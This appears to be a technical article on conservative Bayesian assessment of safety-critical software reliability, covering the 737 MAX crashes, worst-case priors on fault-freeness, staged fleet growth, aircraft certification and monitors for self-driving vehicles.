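The two 737 MAX crashes, which happened more than five years after Bishop's paper, show how his model's assumptions can fail. The first aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018 and the second on 10 March 2019. According to Daniels and Tudor, an unsafe requirement made the MCAS flight-control software apply full nose-down trim after the failure of a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

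The difficulty here was that the safeguards did not hold. The number of faults was not the problem, since one dangerous requirement was enough, and neither was diagnosis, since Boeing was already preparing a software change before the second crash. If only one dangerous failure in a thousand led to an accident, two accidents would take 2,000 dangerous failures on average, which is hard to believe of a new fleet in so short a time. When p_acc, the probability that a dangerous failure leads to an accident, is close to one, the failure that reveals the fault is likely to be a crash. The basic formula then allows one accident even with a single fault and a certain fix.

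The second accident happened during the delay. The FAA had estimated that, without a fix, there would be an average of one crash every two or three years over the life of the fleet. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents would have been between 11% and 17%. The fleet was smaller then than it would later become, so the estimated risk for those months was somewhat lower. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have prevented the second, but not the deaths in the first.

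## Using failure-free operation and a cautious prior belief

The fault-fixing bound relies on failures to reveal faults, but another argument concerns the chance that software will never fail. It builds on Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 point that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) used that evidence to predict reliability. Their paper appeared just before Bishop's in the same conference volume, and he later worked with them to apply the approach to fleets that grow in stages.

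Fault-freeness means the absence of any fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Fault-free software has a pfd of zero, so it will not fail however long it runs. If P is the prior probability that a program is fault-free, the probability R(t) that it survives t demands satisfies

R(t) ≥ P

for every t. Take a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. An assessor who wants to be 90% sure that it will survive them all could try to show that its pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵. A 90% probability of fault-freeness gives at least the same confidence, and would still give it for a million demands.

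The 1993 calculation has no such floor. Its gamma prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so the predicted chance of survival falls towards zero as t grows, whatever the test results. An assessor who thinks a program might be fault-free has to include that possibility in the prior, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

The assessor needs evidence about how bad the software could be if it has faults, as well as confidence that it has none. Strigini and Povyakalo argued that 90% confidence in fault-freeness would meet the aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the lifetime of an aircraft type. But few people would accept the software if, in the other 10% of cases, it failed on one flight in a hundred. Failure-free operation can provide some evidence about how often faulty software would fail.

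### Finding the worst prior

Updating on that evidence normally requires a complete prior for the pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo doubted that experts could supply one. People judge probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but a software expert sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had already introduced the method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can justify, and the analyst then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

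In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105, because the remaining 1% probability might belong to a system that always fails. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case chance drops to 0.00057. More testing cannot bring it below 0.0005 unless the expert also allows some chance that the system has no faults. They warned that the worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another, so their result could not simply be reused to predict survival over many demands.

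Strigini and Povyakalo solved that second problem. Suppose a system has handled n demands without failing and the assessor wants the probability that it will handle m more. The worst prior puts weight P on a pfd of zero and all the remaining weight on a single value q. If the assessor instead spread the remaining weight over several values, keeping the system's chance of surviving the n demands the same, the n successes would shift belief towards the lower values and raise the predicted probability.

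The predicted chance of survival is then

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

and the analyst chooses q to make this as small as possible. If q is close to zero, even the faulty version hardly ever fails. If q is close to one, the faulty version would almost certainly have failed already, so the successes show that the software is fault-free. The most damaging value lies in between, where faulty software has a good chance of passing the test and then failing in service.

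When m equals n, let x = (1 − q)^n, the chance that the faulty version survives the test. R is smallest when x = √P/(1 + √P), which gives

R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

If software passes a test without failure, the probability that it will pass a second test of the same length is at least 0.83 when P, the prior probability that it is fault-free, is 0.5, and at least 0.97 when P is 0.9. The 1993 calculation, which gave every failure rate equal weight, produced 0.5. With P = 0.5 and a test of 1,000 demands, the worst case occurs when faulty software has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.0009. Such software would have had a 41% chance of passing the first test.

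A prior that looks pessimistic can therefore produce an optimistic prediction. If the assessor keeps P at 0.5 but treats every pfd between zero and one as equally likely when there are faults, faulty software would fail on half of all demands on average. After 1,000 successes, this prior gives only about a 0.05% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands, compared with 17% in the worst case, because most of the faulty programs it allows for are so unreliable that the test has already ruled them out.

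The prediction weakens as the future period it covers gets longer. With P = 0.9, the worst-case probability of failure-free operation is 0.94 over a period five times as long as past operation, and it approaches 0.9 as the period grows. The prediction is much stronger when the test is longer than the service life. If a protection system passes 1,000 test demands and will face 100 real ones, the worst case is 0.97 for P = 0.5 and above 0.99 for P = 0.9. The method therefore suits reactor protection well.

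### Growing a fleet in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, used the theorem to decide how quickly a new fleet can expand. A regulator or manufacturer chooses a required confidence that no accident will happen. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the evidence currently supports that confidence. It equals k times the amount of past operation, where k depends only on P and the required confidence. With P = 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, k is 5.

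If the fleet stays the same size, two months without an accident support another ten. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. When vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, as in Bishop's avionics example. Reaching k + 1 times the present total therefore takes √(k + 1) times as long as the fleet has already run, and the time still to come is

√(k + 1) − 1

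times the time already elapsed. For k = 5 this is 1.45, so one year without an accident supports about 17 more months. For k = 10 it is 2.32, although the 2021 preprint by Bishop and colleagues mistakenly gave 3.58.

The table shows how large P must be for different horizons.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Calendar time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of time elapsed | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
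|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who gives software a 50% chance of being fault-free can still claim 95% confidence that it will run without failure for a further period one-fifth as long as its failure-free operation so far. To make a claim for a period 100 times as long as that operation, the assessor must beforehand be almost as confident that the software is fault-free as the claim requires. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged this limit, which agrees with what Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993.

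Sudden fleet growth can shorten the horizon sharply. In one simulation, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which would support another ten years at that fleet size. When the factory starts delivering ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. If it delivers only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below about 15 months.

Each accident-free period is evidence for extending the trial. If P is justified, the chance at the outset that the software ever causes an accident is at most 1 − P, or 8% in this example, however often the regulator extends the trial.

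### A possible explanation of aircraft certification

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Strigini and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed that aviation regulators already reason this way without saying so. DO-178C sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they compared. Much of this work examines requirements and code and does not measure how often the software fails. They suggested that meeting more objectives justifies a higher P, which supports a prediction about failures.

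Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million. On this theory, regulators need enough confidence only for the first months of service with a small fleet. Those months provide evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

Under the theorem, the flight tests contribute little at first. With P = 0.9 and 1,000 successful test flights, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10,000 flights is 0.93, only slightly above the 0.9 floor. The number of systems on an aircraft adds to the difficulty. If 100 critical systems each independently have a 99% chance of being fault-free, the chance that all 100 are fault-free is only 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require P = 0.999 for each system.

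Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed two ways to estimate P. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. The other was to count how many such systems had never failed in service. They also wanted to ask certifiers whether the theory seemed plausible. The paper's account fits current practice, but it gives no results, so it offers no evidence that certifiers' confidence in software is justified.

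### Where the prior confidence comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggested two ways to estimate P. One uses a company's record of building a series of similar products with the same process that turned out to be fault-free. The other combines the share of faults that the company's checks are known to catch with an estimate of how many faults were there to begin with. Both depend on knowing that earlier products had no faults, which even a long and successful service life cannot prove.

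They therefore also allowed a weaker belief, that the pfd is either zero or extremely small. Over a short enough period, the two beliefs lead to nearly the same prediction. Bishop, Bloomfield and their co-authors thought experts would find it easier to argue that a system has no faults, at least if the system is simple. An expert can point to a simple design and a formal proof as reasons to think the developers made no mistakes. It is harder to explain why a system too complex to be perfect should still have a pfd below some tiny figure.

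P is also related to N, the number of dangerous faults in the fault-fixing bound. If similar programs average one dangerous fault each and the faults are scattered at random, about 37% of the programs have none, so P is about 0.37. If one program in ten contains all the faults, P is 0.9. Clustering therefore strengthens the case for fault-freeness, although it weakens the fault-fixing bound. An assessor would need data to know which pattern applies, and Strigini and Povyakalo conceded that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. They expected the method to be most useful, for now, to organisations that keep good internal records.

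### When past operation is a poor guide

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A claim of fault-freeness still holds if the mix of demands changes, provided that the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same. The operating record is less useful under different conditions, since a summer of safe driving is weak evidence about safety in winter. If developers update the software, they need separate grounds for thinking that the new version is at least as safe. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, studied how operation before a change can still count as evidence of reliability afterward when an assessor has some prior confidence in fault-freeness.

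The calculation also treats demands as independent, which was part of the dispute with Daniels and Tudor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when an assessor doubts that independence. They assessed confidence that the pfd is below a required limit, rather than the chance of operating without failure for a given period. A long run of successes could mean that the software is good, but it could also mean that the test cases are all easy or that the program checking the results misses failures.

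If the assessor believes only that the pfd is probably very low, more successes can eventually reduce confidence, because such a long run looks suspicious. If the assessor also gives some weight to the possibility that the software is fault-free, confidence keeps rising but levels off at about P/(P + φ), where φ is the prior probability that successes and failures tend to cluster. With P = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the limit is 0.875. More tests of the same kind cannot raise confidence above this limit, so the assessor has to check the tests themselves.

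### Self-driving vehicles

Bishop and colleagues used self-driving vehicles as their main example because road testing alone cannot show whether they are safe enough. The United States has roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death. Even if an assessor were already 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than required, it would take 69 million miles.

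The software that steers such a vehicle relies on machine learning. Engineers cannot verify it as they would a small conventional program, so nobody could justify a substantial P for it. But manufacturers also fit separate safety monitors that detect danger and can stop the vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these monitors might not need machine learning, in which case engineers could verify them by established methods. They suggested basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, had proved free of safety faults, then reducing it to allow for doubts about the data.

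A monitor that detects a fixed obstacle with a laser sensor and applies the brakes can be quite simple. Bishop and colleagues thought such monitors could support a useful P for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where few people or vehicles behave unpredictably, but not for cars on public roads. Traffic creates dangers that are hard to detect and have no simple remedy, and a car that stopped whenever the situation was unclear would be of little use. P must also cover faults in the monitor's specification.

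For cars on public roads, they offered only an approximation for the first stage of testing. Suppose the developers are 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, a car that met this limit would have at most a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to treat as zero. If P = 0.8 and the required confidence is 90%, k is 3, so a month of safe driving by one car supports a month of testing with three cars.

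Failure-free operation cannot continue for the life of a large fleet, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident. If the cars exactly meet a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres, there is a 10% chance of an accident within the first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within about 70 million.

### After the first failure

A single dangerous failure proves that the software has a fault, so the probability of fault-freeness drops to zero. Because the assessor has made no claim about how bad faulty software might be, the worst-case chance of surviving further demands is also zero. Strigini and Povyakalo considered this a strength. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its operators normally withdraw it and investigate, and the old argument for its safety no longer applies. Bishop's 2013 argument allows for failures and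 still sets a limit on the accidents that follow.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to systems that have failed. Confidence can recover after a failure only if the assessor has also stated beliefs about the pfd of faulty software. In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free and almost certain that any faults leave the pfd below 10⁻⁵. After a failure, later successes can raise the worst-case chance of surviving 10,000 more demands to at most 0.905. If the assessor is almost certain only that the pfd is below 10⁻³, the limit is about 0.00005.

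They also showed how much more testing this caution requires. An assessor who considers every pfd equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number can rise to 46,861. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320.

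The record of a failure must also identify the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a vehicle monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Their assessor believes that the monitor is probably very reliable but does not know how its rare errors divide between the two types. Enough further successes will restore the required confidence if the log records only that one error occurred, but no number of successes will if the log shows that the error was a false alarm. In the worst case, a reliable monitor errs only by missing dangers, so the false alarm must have come from an unreliable one.

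The assessor therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the less detailed log, despite assuming the worst at every step. The assessor can regain confidence after a fully recorded error only if they can justify a minimum probability for each type of error separately.
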